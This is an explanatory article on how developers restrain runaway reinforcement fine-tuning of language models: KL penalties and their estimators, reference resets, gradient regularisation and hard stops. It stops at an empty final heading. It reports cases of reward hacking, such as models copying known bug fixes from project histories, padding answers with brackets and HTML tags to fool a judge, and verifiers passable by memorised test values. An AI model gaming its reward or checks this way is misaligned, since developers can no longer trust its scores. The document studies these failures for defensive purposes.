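# Hard stops versus soft penalties for runaway reinforcement fine-tuning

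## Runaway fine-tuning and the two kinds of restraint

Reinforcement fine-tuning is a stage in training a large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. The model can already write fluent text when this stage begins. The developer has it answer prompts, scores the answers automatically, and adjusts it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. But the score only approximates what the developer wants, so past some point it can keep rising while the answers get worse.

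Developers restrain runaway fine-tuning in two ways. A soft penalty is a term in the training objective that lowers the model's score for moving away from where it started. A hard stop, also called a tripwire, is a rule that halts, pauses or rolls back a training run when a monitored number crosses a limit. Penalties are standard in published training recipes. Hard stops are harder for outsiders to observe, though in 2026 some developers disclosed that they had paused or rolled back real runs.

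### The training loop

Researchers call the model under training the policy. For any prompt, the policy assigns a probability to every possible response, and it answers by drawing one response from that distribution. A single training step goes like this:

1. The developer takes a batch of prompts from a prepared set.
2. The policy samples several responses to each prompt.
3. A scoring program gives each response a number, the reward.
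4. An optimiser changes the model's weights slightly, so that responses with higher rewards become more probable and responses with lower rewards less so.

The next step starts from the changed policy, and the loop repeats hundreds or thousands of times. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the technical report on a reasoning model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a first round of reinforcement learning that used 32 questions per step, with 16 sampled responses per question, and a second round that ran for 1,700 steps.

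DeepSeek's algorithm compares each response with the others to the same prompt. Suppose 4 of the 16 responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so the optimiser makes the four successes, which are 0.75 above average, more likely and the twelve failures, which are 0.25 below, less likely. If all 16 earn the same reward, none differs from the average and the prompt contributes no update. The optimiser gets no information about why a response scored well, so it reinforces a correct proof and a lucky guess equally if they earn the same reward.

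### Reward models and verifiers

The reward comes from one of two sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, and the developer trains a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. The reward model then scores the policy's responses. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program called a verifier checks the response and sets the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on these methods, gives the example of a prompt asking for the sum of the primes below 20. The verifier extracts the final answer and awards 1 if it is 77. For a prompt asking for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the verifier runs the code and checks a few known values.

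A reward model is a proxy that predicts the judgements of particular raters in a controlled setting, and it makes errors. Some reward models are even further removed from what they are meant to measure. For example, DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses that another of its models had ranked.

A verifier is also a proxy, though this is less obvious because its verdicts look objective. It checks only what someone wrote it to check. Lambert's Fibonacci tests cover three inputs, so a function that stored those three answers would pass. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) builds the same gap into a small experiment. The model must replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule table, but the verifier checks only the last pair. A response with only the last pair right earns full reward.

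Researchers disagree about how much such gaps matter. Lambert considers models robust to over-optimisation in mathematics and code, which is why most RLVR setups do without a reward model. However, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes experiments that trained one policy against several deliberately weakened verifiers while an exact verifier also scored every response. After 150 steps with one of the weakened verifiers, its score was 0.940, while the true score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. One of the four kinds of weakness did no harm.

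The score that training maximises is usually called the proxy reward, and the quality the developer wants is called the gold reward. The term "gold" comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used a large reward model in place of human judges because collecting enough human judgements was too expensive. Later experiments use other substitutes. For example, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three leading models from different companies and counts a criterion as met only when all three agree. It treats the panel as a stronger reference rather than as the truth, which is the right way to read most "gold" scores.

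### Over-optimisation and reward hacking

Over-optimisation is the stage of training when proxy reward still rises but gold reward falls. DeepSeek encountered it with the helpfulness reward model, when the model's reward rose while its performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, declined. A helpfulness score isn't meant to measure contest programming, so the decline is more direct evidence of damage to reasoning than of lost helpfulness. DeepSeek therefore confined preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps.

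This differs from overfitting, the more familiar failure in machine learning, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An over-optimised policy may earn high proxy reward on new prompts too, because the problem is in what the reward measures.

Reward hacking means earning proxy reward without doing the intended task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an early case in which an agent playing a boat-racing game circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets, and outscored human players by 20 percent on average without finishing the race. Language models now do the equivalent in real software. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes training a model to repair bugs in open-source projects, with a reward that depended on completing the repair. The projects' public histories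 already contain the true fixes. The team had removed the obvious traces of them from the training environment, but later in training the model found other routes to the fixes and copied them. The team then blocked those routes, inspected the model's work by hand, and found the behaviour effectively gone. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes similar behaviour in an experiment with uncleaned environments.

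Reward hacking and over-optimisation overlap, and DeepSeek labels its Codeforces result "reward hacking", but the distinction is still useful. Reward hacking describes what a response does, and one response can be enough to show it. Over-optimisation describes two curves diverging over a run. It can happen without any single response that a reader would call cheating, for instance when answers grow a little more padded and flattering each week.

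### What makes a run "runaway"

A fine-tuning run is runaway when the reward drives the policy away from the intended behaviour and the drift continues unless something intervenes. Ordinary training updates are enough to cause this. Suppose one response in ten uses a shortcut that always earns full reward, while honest attempts succeed half the time. The update makes the shortcut more probable, so the next batch contains more of it and later updates reinforce it again. Nothing in the loop counteracts this, and the pressure fades only when nearly every response uses the shortcut, because then the rewards within each group are equal and the updates vanish. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) calls it almost a tautology that hacking which succeeds in training grows stronger.

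Runaway fine-tuning can be gradual. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from*, published in April 2026, traces how its models came to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Training for an optional "Nerdy" personality had given high rewards to creature metaphors, and the habit spread across model generations, partly because OpenAI trained later models on outputs containing it. According to figures relayed in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the Nerdy personality produced two thirds of them while accounting for 2.5 percent of responses. OpenAI writes that the habit "crept in subtly", unlike ordinary bugs, which show up as a plunging test score or a spiking training metric.

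Numerical collapse is a different failure, in which the training machinery breaks down and the reward crashes. A common cause is that developers generate responses with one piece of software and compute updates with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same policy's outputs. *Beyond Precision* (2026) finds that this mismatch changes during training. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports single tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds text, with a probability above 0.4 in one system and around 0.01 in the other. Where such tokens appeared, the policy's output became far more random, the updates grew sharply and the reward declined. An engineer watching the reward curve will notice this, but may see nothing wrong in a runaway run because its reward curve looks excellent.

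Usage is inconsistent. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) uses "collapse" to describe models that lost performance on real tasks after training on a measure of their own confidence. It attributes the failure to policies maximising the proxy, which makes it a case of runaway training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of training failures, has a more useful division, with one family for failures in which the model stops exploring and another for those in which the optimised number climbs as real quality drops.

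### Measuring drift in nats

To restrain drift, a developer needs a measure of it. The usual one is KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) from the reference policy, a fixed model that is usually the checkpoint where training began. For one prompt, write p(y) for the probability that the policy gives to response y, and q(y) for the probability that the reference policy gives to it. Then

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · ln[ p(y) / q(y) ]

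where the sum runs over all possible responses. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

If a prompt has only two possible responses, an honest attempt and a shortcut, the reference policy might give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. After some training, the policy gives each 0.5. The honest attempt contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) = −0.29, and the shortcut contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.80. The KL divergence is their sum, about 0.51 nats. If training continues until the shortcut has probability 0.9, the divergence reaches 1.76 nats. Swapping the two policies in the first calculation gives 0.37 nats instead of 0.51, so KL divergence is not a true distance, although researchers often call it one.

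A real policy has too many possible responses to sum over, so developers estimate the KL divergence by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to each. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in their runs without a penalty.

### Penalties and hard stops

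A KL penalty subtracts KL divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β, from the reward in the training objective. Its effect depends on how much reward the policy gains by drifting. In the two-response example, suppose the shortcut always receives a reward of 1 and the honest attempt averages 0.5. Moving from the reference policy to even odds raises the average reward from 0.55 to 0.75, a gain of 0.20. With β at 0.1, the penalty for that move is only 0.05, so training still favors it. With β at 1, the penalty is 0.51, and the policy settles much closer to its starting point. The penalty acts on every update from the first step, including updates that improve the model honestly. It does not halt the run at any value of β, so training continues even when β is too small to offset the shortcut's extra reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives that the effect of using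 an imperfect proxy grows exponentially as the weight on the penalty shrinks.

A hard stop leaves the objective alone. Until it acts, the run is identical to one with no restraint at all. It has four parts:

- The signal is the number that the developer monitors, such as KL divergence or a test score.
- The threshold is the value at which the rule applies. Signal and threshold together make up the trigger.
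- The action is what happens when the trigger fires. The developer may end the run, pause it for inspection, or roll it back, which means restoring an earlier checkpoint and discarding the training done since.
- The rule for restarting states what must change before training resumes.

For example, a developer might test the policy every 50 steps on a fixed set of problems. If the score falls three points below its best, the developer would restore the best checkpoint and resume training only after someone has repaired the reward. People tend to forget the repair, but if training resumes from an old checkpoint with the same reward, the policy has the same incentives and may well learn the same shortcut.

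DeepSeek's 400-step allowance for preference rewards has no trigger in this sense, although it resembles a hard stop, because it would have ended at the same step whether the model was improving or deteriorating. The entropy floor in *What Broke & Why* is a hard stop because it ends training early when the variety of the policy's output drops too low, though it is meant to catch collapse rather than reward hacking.

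Some designs fall between the two. A developer can set a target for KL divergence and let β adapt, rising when the policy is beyond the target and falling when it is short of it. Like a hard stop, this method responds to a monitored signal, but it only changes the strength of the penalty and never pauses training. A rule can also end a single episode, meaning one attempt at a task, while the run continues. Lambert describes the classic exercise of balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the episode ends once the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart leaves its track. The policy receives a reward of 1 for every step it survives, so ending early reduces its total reward and it learns to stay within the limits. The episode limit therefore works partly as a penalty, whereas stopping a whole run teaches the policy nothing because no reward depends on it.

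Three signals are the main candidates for these restraints. KL divergence from the reference policy measures how far the policy has moved, whatever the reason. Reward-model disagreement is the spread among the scores that several reward models (an ensemble) give to the same response. A wide spread suggests that the response is unlike those the models were trained on. A held-out judge is an evaluator that scores the policy during training but never contributes to its reward. If its score falls while proxy reward rises, that is direct evidence of over-optimisation, provided the judge is sound.

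## How a KL penalty works and who reports using one

With a KL penalty in the objective, training no longer aims for the policy that earns the most proxy reward. It aims for a compromise between the reward and the reference policy, and a short formula gives that compromise exactly. With p and q again standing for the policy's and the reference policy's probabilities, and r(y) for the proxy reward, the objective is

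J(p) = E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(p ‖ q)

where E[ ] is the average over the policy's own responses. Training looks for the p that makes J as large as possible.

### The policy at the optimum

Lambert, in *Regularization*, derives the solution as follows:

1. KL divergence is the average of ln[ p(y) / q(y) ] over the policy's responses, so both terms of J are averages over the same responses and combine into one.
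2. Dividing by −β turns the problem into minimising the average of ln[ p(y) / q(y) ] − r(y)/β.
3. Define a new distribution, p*(y) = q(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z. The constant Z is the sum of q(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.
4. In terms of p*, the quantity to minimise is KL(p ‖ p*) − ln Z. The policy has no influence on Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the minimum is at p = p*.

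The best policy is therefore the reference policy with every response reweighted by exp(r/β). Comparing two responses, a and b, removes Z:

p*(a) / p*(b) = [ q(a) / q(b) ] · exp( [ r(a) − r(b) ] / β )

Only the difference in reward between responses matters, and its effect is exponential. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, so a value of β means little without the reward scale.

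Suppose the reference policy answers a prompt honestly 99% of the time and uses an exploit 1% of the time, and the exploit earns 1 more reward than the honest answer. With the penalty weight β at 1, the exploit's odds are multiplied by e, about 2.7, and the optimal policy uses it about 2.7% of the time. With β at 0.5, the multiplier is e², about 7.4, and the share rises to 6.9%. With β at 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the share is 99.6%. The share passes half once β falls below about 0.22.

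If the reference policy uses an exploit 1% of the time, a policy that always uses it is ln(1/0.01) = 4.6 nats away, so the KL penalty for it is at most 4.6β. With β at 1, the penalty is 4.6, far more than the extra reward from the exploit. With β at 0.1, it is only 0.46, which is less than the extra reward, so the policy still gains by using the exploit. A large enough reward error outweighs the penalty, and heavy-tailed errors, in which a few responses receive enormous undeserved scores, can outweigh almost any penalty.

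The formula does not distinguish deserved rewards from undeserved ones. If the 1% response were a rare correct proof and the 99% response a common mistake, the same three values of β would give the proof probabilities of 2.7%, 6.9% and 99.6%. A coefficient large enough to suppress rare exploits also suppresses rare good answers, so developers of reasoning models are tempted to drop the penalty.

The right coefficient also depends on the starting model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, turns the formula round for a verifier that awards only 0 or 1. If the reference policy passes the verifier with probability A, and the developer wants the optimum to pass with probability μ, then

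β = 1 / ( ln[ μ/(1 − μ) ] + ln[ (1 − A)/A ] )

For a target pass rate of 90%, β should be about 0.23 if the reference policy passes 10% of the time, but 0.45 if it passes half the time. Dymetman suggests that developers choose the target, μ, and estimate the reference policy's pass rate, A, by running the verifier on a batch of its responses. This makes β easier to interpret but doesn't make the verifier more accurate, since a response that fools the verifier still counts as a pass.

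A real network may also be unable to reach the distribution the formula describes. Dymetman illustrates this with 27 possible responses, each a string of three symbols, and a verifier that accepts a string when its first and last symbols match. Nine strings pass, and for small β the formula spreads the probability across all nine in roughly the reference policy's proportions. The policy in this example chooses its last symbol by looking only at the middle one, so it cannot represent that distribution. With β at 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on the three strings that repeat a single symbol. With β at 0.1, it put 97% on one string, even though the penalty was still in the objective.

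### Where the penalty goes and how developers estimate it

A language model generates one token at a time, so the log-ratio for a whole response, ln[ p(y) / q(y) ], is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. Training code runs each sampled response through both models and computes a penalty for each token from the two probabilities. The sum normally includes the reasoning tokens, so the penalty also keeps the chain of thought close to the reference policy's style.

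The developer can put this penalty in the reward or in the loss, which is the quantity the optimiser minimises. Early RLHF, which used an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation), put it in the reward. The code subtracts β times the penalty from the score and treats the result as a fixed number, like any other reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the DeepSeek algorithm that compares responses to the same prompt, puts the penalty in the loss. The code adds it as a separate term and differentiates through it.

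There are three common estimators of the penalty itself. Writing ρ for q/p, the reference policy's probability divided by the policy's, they are

k1 = −ln ρ

k2 = ½ (ln ρ)²

k3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

In the earlier example of an honest attempt and a shortcut, the policy at one point gives each a probability of 0.5, while the reference policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The true divergence is 0.51 nats. The estimator k1 is −0.59 on the honest attempt and 1.61 on the shortcut, which average to 0.51. The k3 values are 0.21 and 0.81, which also average to 0.51. The k2 values are 0.17 and 1.30, which average to 0.73, above the true divergence. Many developers prefer k3 because it is never negative, so its estimates often scatter less.

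However, training uses the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator with the right average can have the wrong gradient. *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduces each variant to one number, the weight with which an update pushes down the probability of a sampled response. The correct weight is ln(p/q). Putting k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss produces this weight, even though k2 is a biased estimate of the divergence. Putting k1 in the loss gives every response a weight of 1, regardless of its probability under the reference policy, so the penalty's effects cancel out on average. A developer who did this would have no working penalty, even though the KL estimate on the dashboard would look sensible.

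GRPO uses k3 in the loss, which gives a weight of 1 − q/p. This is close to the correct weight only while the policy is close to the reference. If training has raised an exploit's probability from 0.1% to near certainty, the correct weight is about 6.9, but k3's weight is just below 1. For responses that have become much less likely than under the reference, k3 pushes the probability back up very strongly, but the policy rarely samples those responses.

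Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems at several values of β, with one update per batch of responses. The table combines their results with Liu and colleagues' analysis.

| Penalty | Gradient | Training in Shah and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
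| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable |
| k2 in the loss | Correct | Not tested |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| k3 in the loss (GRPO) | Biased | Stable |

The only tested variant with an unbiased gradient also produced better models, both on mathematics and on university-level science questions outside the training task. With k1 in the loss, the Llama model was unstable at every coefficient tested except 0.1. But k3 in the loss trained stably despite its bias, so a biased gradient doesn't always make training unstable.

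These gradient results assume that the policy has not changed since it generated the responses. Many developers reuse a batch of responses for several updates, and in that case none of the variants Shah and colleagues studied has an unbiased gradient. Liu and colleagues add that code that puts the penalty in the loss commonly omits the correction for reused responses. Two developers who report the same β may therefore be restraining their policies quite differently.

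### Letting the coefficient adapt

A fixed β sets the price of drift and leaves the amount of drift to the training run. The first paper to apply RLHF to language models, by Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, did the reverse. It fixed a target for KL divergence and adjusted β to reach it. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, gives the update rule:

e = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · e)

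The first line calculates the relative error and limits it to 20% in either direction. The second changes β in proportion to that limited error. If the target is 6 nats and the measured divergence is 9, the relative error is 0.5, which is cut to 0.2, and β rises by 2%. No update can raise β by more than that, so doubling it takes about 35 updates, and a policy that suddenly finds an exploit can change a lot in that time.

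With this rule, runs with different random seeds end up at about the same KL divergence, which makes experiments comparable. But the rule controls only how far the policy moves, not in which direction. Always using the exploit in the 1% example produces a KL divergence of 4.6 nats, which is below a target of 6. If the policy falls short of the target, the rule even lowers the penalty on further drift.

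According to Lambert, developers have mostly gone back to a small fixed coefficient, or to no penalty in many recipes for reasoning models. TRL, a widely used training library, has removed its adaptive controller.

### Moving the reference policy

In a long run, the KL penalty against a fixed reference policy keeps growing as the policy improves, and it can eventually outweigh the reward. A reference reset addresses this by replacing the reference policy with the current policy during training. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for prolonged training, resets the reference periodically, and Liu and colleagues credit the resets with solving the performance problem that had led others to drop the penalty.

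Resetting the reference model weakens the restraint. According to the formula for the optimum, each stage multiplies the odds of a response by exp(r/β) again, so n stages that each reach their optimum have the same result as one stage with β divided by n. In the 1% example with β at 0.5, the exploit's share is 6.9% after one stage, 36% after two and 80% after three. The measured KL divergence returns to zero at each reset, so an engineer watching it could see a small number throughout.

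In practice, resets can still improve the result. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a separate, stronger reward model as the gold reward. The smallest Pythia model, with 1 billion parameters, beat the reference summaries 62.2% of the time with an ordinary KL penalty and 78.1% with resets. Resets helped three of the four models and made almost no difference to the fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (82.5% without resets and 82.0% with them).

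Lowering β did not work as well as resets at any value that Ackermann and colleagues tried, which suggests that resets do more than weaken the penalty. Their explanation is that the path the policy takes during training matters, as well as where it ends up. After each reset, the gradient is large and the reward climbs quickly. If training continues after the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in a region where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward. The reward model was more accurate on responses from policies in such regions.

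### Gradient regularisation as a rival

This explanation suggests penalising the size of the gradient directly, without any reference policy. Ackermann and colleagues call this gradient regularisation. The objective becomes

E[ r(y) ] − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where J is now the average reward alone, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the model's weights, and γ sets the strength. The idea is that exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. A wrong answer may fool a judge only with one peculiar arrangement of brackets, and a small change to it loses the reward. A good answer usually stays good if the wording changes slightly. Penalising large gradients steers the policy towards the broad peaks.

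Calculating the penalty exactly would take a lot of computation, so the method approximates it. The code computes the gradient, moves the weights a small step along it, computes the gradient again from the same responses, and uses the difference between the two gradients. In one reported set-up, this raised the time for a policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which is slight compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

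The most useful comparison trains small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of primary-school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. One is a program that checks the answer and its format. The other is a small language model acting as judge. The figures are true accuracy on test problems:

| Restraint | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
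| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a restraint, the policy learned to exploit the judge by adding superfluous brackets and HTML tags, and the larger model's accuracy fell from 37.5% before training to 1.9%. The KL penalty prevented most of that damage, and gradient regularisation worked even better. When the program provided the reward, there was much less to exploit, and the KL penalty did not help the larger model and made the smaller one worse.

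Gradient regularisation also performed best in an RLHF experiment on general instructions. The 3-billion-parameter model won 59.2% of its comparisons when trained with gradient regularisation, 52.8% with a KL penalty and 44.2% with neither. The results are encouraging, but the models are tiny by current standards. The method also depends on exploits being sharp peaks in the reward. If a judge simply prefers longer answers, nearly every long answer is an exploit, so the peak is broad and a penalty on the gradient does little. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method could make hacking worse in such cases, although they didn't see this happen.

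### The dispute over dropping the penalty

DAPO and Dr. GRPO, two 2025 revisions of GRPO, argued for removing the KL penalty from verifier-based training. As Dymetman summarises their argument, the penalty restricts a model more than necessary when it is learning long chains of thought. A base model rarely writes pages of careful reasoning, so a policy that learns to do so has to move far from the base model.

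The type of reward strengthens this case. A reward model learns from responses that an early version of the policy wrote, so it becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from them. A KL penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate. A program that compares a final number with the right answer doesn't lose accuracy when the policy's style changes. The penalty also requires the developer to keep a second model available and run every response through it.

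On-policy training may itself provide some of the same protection. Lambert reports experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which models trained on their own samples tended to find solutions close to the starting model, even without a penalty. Lambert also shows the public logs of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained with β at 0. Over about a million episodes, the verifier's reward climbed while the KL divergence rose and then fluctuated, a pattern Lambert calls healthy.

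*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of the 2026 experiments with a KL penalty. The paper describes how Ant Group and its university partners trained a trillion-parameter model to reason by reinforcement learning alone. They tested the penalty on a smaller related model with 104 billion parameters, because comparisons on the full model were too expensive. Training stayed stable with the penalty. Without it, the training software and the generation software gave increasingly different probabilities to the same tokens, the variety of the output collapsed, and the reward crashed.

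Tang and colleagues removed the penalty from the later stages of the recipe, even though it had appeared to help. After the first stage, they fine-tuned the original base model on short, correct solutions that the trained policy had written, which nearly closed the gap between the two pieces of software. They then resumed reinforcement learning with a different loss and no penalty. The trillion-parameter model's score on the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 88.1% to 92.5% during the next stage.

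At a much smaller scale, a penalty failed to prevent a collapse. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic puzzle with GRPO. GRPO normally also uses clipping, which limits how far several updates on the same batch can move the policy. Clipping compares the current policy with the one that generated the responses, so it has no effect when there is only one update per batch, because the two policies are identical.

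In that setting the run collapsed within 800 steps. With a KL penalty added (β = 0.001), the reward still fell to zero around step 900. Training remained stable when Zhang and colleagues instead skipped updates on responses to which the policy already assigned a very high probability. They argue that the penalty limits average drift but allows individual updates that are unusually disruptive. However, 0.001 was the only coefficient they tried in this test. In a related set-up, with an algorithm that has no clipping, a sufficiently strong KL penalty did prevent collapse.

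Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, tested the penalty with a much worse proxy. They rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model for confidence in its own output, and no program checked its code. All four versions of this reward eventually damaged the model. In the main runs, responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to around 1,000 while confidence rose.

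A KL penalty with β at 0.005 slowed the decline for some of the rewards but did not prevent it. When self-certainty was the reward, accuracy was 13.0% at step 80 with the penalty and 9.3% at step 200 without it. This comparison exaggerates the penalty's benefit because the run without it had much longer to deteriorate. For two other rewards, final accuracy was slightly higher with the penalty (14.2% against 13.9%, and 14.1% against 13.3%). For the fourth, it was lower (12.7% against 13.9%). Using real tests as the reward, with no penalty, gave 15.4%.

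### Stability and reward hacking are separate problems

Much of this dispute is about two different problems, numerical collapse and reward hacking, and a penalty that prevents one may not prevent the other.

Tang and colleagues set β at 0.0001, with a reward of up to 2 points per response. For an exploit with a starting probability of 1%, the highest possible penalty is 4.6 × 0.0001, or about 0.0005, which is too small to deter a policy from an exploit worth a whole point. Even this weak penalty helped to prevent numerical collapse, perhaps because it acts on every token at every step and opposes small errors before they build up. The result is good evidence that a KL penalty can stabilise a run, but very weak evidence about reward hacking. The failure that Zhang and colleagues found is also very weak evidence about reward hacking, because the reward itself crashed.

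The experiments with a judge and with self-confidence are relevant to reward hacking because the proxy reward rose while quality fell. With the judge, the penalty helped a great deal for the larger model but only a little for the smaller one. With the confidence rewards, it helped modestly at best. This variation is roughly what would be expected from the formula, since the penalty's effect depends on β, the size of the reward error, and how likely the exploit was at the start, and all three differ between these experiments.

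Developers now have more direct tools for stability than a KL penalty. Lambert describes a shift in focus from how far the model drifts from its starting point to the gap between the policy being updated and the one that generated the responses. This gap grows when an agent takes many turns to finish a task and the developer generates responses while training continues. In TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, instability increased past 10 turns and was absent below 5. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe uses no KL penalty (β = 0).

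Several developers now discard the update for any token if the two versions of the policy assign it probabilities that are too different. This addresses the source of the numerical problem and needs no reference policy. It doesn't protect against reward hacking, because both versions can assign the same probability to an exploit. A developer who replaces the KL penalty with such a method still addresses the numerical problem but loses whatever protection the penalty gave against reward hacking.

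### What developers report

Published settings mostly come from companies and institutes that release their models' weights. The last column of the table lists the source of each entry. If the source isn't the developer, the entry is a summary by other researchers. A dash means the source gives no figure.

| Developer and model | KL penalty | β | Reference resets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | Yes, k3 in the loss | 0.001 | Every 400 steps | DeepSeek's technical report |
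| NVIDIA, ProRL (2025) | Yes, k2 in the loss | – | Periodic | Liu and colleagues |
| Moonshot AI, a 2025 Kimi report | Yes, for stability | – | – | Ackermann and colleagues |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2 to K3 | None | None | No reference policy | Lambert |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.5 (2025) | None with rule-based rewards | None | None | Ackermann and colleagues |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 (2026) | None | None | None | Lambert |
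| Ai2, Olmo (2025) | None with rule-based rewards | None | None | Ackermann and colleagues |
| TMax (2026) | None | 0 | None | Lambert |
| Ant Group, Ring-2.5-1T-Zero (2026), first stage | Yes, k3 | 0.0001 | Every 400 steps | Tang and colleagues |
| Ant Group, Ring-2.5-1T-Zero (2026), later stages | None | None | None | Tang and colleagues |

The two entries for Kimi seem to conflict, but they could both be right if they describe different generations of the model or count different terms as a KL penalty. GLM-5's developers say they removed the penalty "to accelerate RL improvement".

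The trend in the table applies to training with verifiers. For RLHF with a learned reward model, Lambert says the KL penalty is still the most popular form of regularisation in 2026. The reasoning recipes that keep a penalty use very small coefficients. Even at DeepSeek's 0.001, a model that went from using an exploit 1% of the time to always using it would lose less than 0.005 of reward, and the resets weaken the penalty further. If these developers are preventing reward hacking, they are doing so mostly by other means, such as better verifiers and closer inspection of the results.

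OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose whether they use a KL penalty for their current models, what coefficient and estimator they choose, or how often they reset the reference policy. OpenAI used to disclose more. Its researchers published the adaptive rule in 2019, and its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, described including a KL penalty in the reward, an approach many later projects copied.

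## Stopping at a KL limit, compared with penalising KL

A KL limit and a KL penalty both use the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. With a limit, the objective contains only the reward, and training stops when the divergence reaches a fixed value. Lambert writes that much of the research on RLHF concerns how to use a "KL budget", a permitted amount of drift from the initial model. In theory, a developer can enforce that budget with a limit or a penalty and get the same policy, but in real training runs the two methods can produce different policies.

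### Three rules that stop on KL

Researchers use "early stopping" for three different rules based on KL divergence, and only one of them limits the policy's total drift.

The mildest rule ends the updates on the current batch, and training continues with a fresh one. PPO, the algorithm used in early RLHF, reuses each batch of responses for several updates. OpenAI's *Proximal Policy Optimization*, the documentation for a teaching version of the algorithm, describes a default of up to 80 policy updates per batch. The code stops sooner if the policy has moved too far from the one that generated the batch, with a KL target that is usually 0.01 or 0.05 nats. Dossa, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Investigation of Early Stopping Optimizations in Proximal Policy Optimization*, tested this check and a more conservative variant called KLE-Rollback. They found that PPO's performance depended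 heavily on the number of updates per batch, and that both versions reduced this dependence.

This check limits how far each batch moves the policy, but not how far the policy moves in total. When successive batches move it in the same direction, the square roots of their KL divergences roughly add up, so ten batches of 0.01 nats each can leave the policy about 1 nat from where it started.

A KL limit on the whole run ends training when the policy's total KL divergence from the reference policy is too high. This rule is the alternative to a KL penalty, and the rest of this section is mostly about it.

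The remaining rule stops a run when KL divergence grows too fast. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use it while searching for good training settings, such as the learning rate. Their system tries many settings on models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and abandons a trial in any of these cases:

- KL divergence rises by more than 15% per step for five steps in a row.
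- The training reward falls by more than 10% per step for five steps in a row.
- The training reward stays at zero for five steps in a row.

Five consecutive rises of 15% double the KL divergence. Chen and colleagues reason that such rapid growth means the policy is changing too much between updates, which makes training unstable. In 48 hours, the search with all three rules found settings that let a 7-billion-parameter model score 88.17% on primary-school mathematics problems, compared with 86.35% without the rules. The benefit comes from spending less time on bad settings. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL rule, because it removes all three rules together.

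A growth rule is poor at catching slow drift. If KL divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, as it did in Gao and colleagues' runs without a penalty, it rises by more than 15% per step until about step 14 and by less after that. Applied literally, the rule would stop an ordinary run of this kind almost immediately, unless measurement noise broke the streak. After about step 14, it would never trigger, however far the policy drifted.

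### When a limit and a penalty are equivalent

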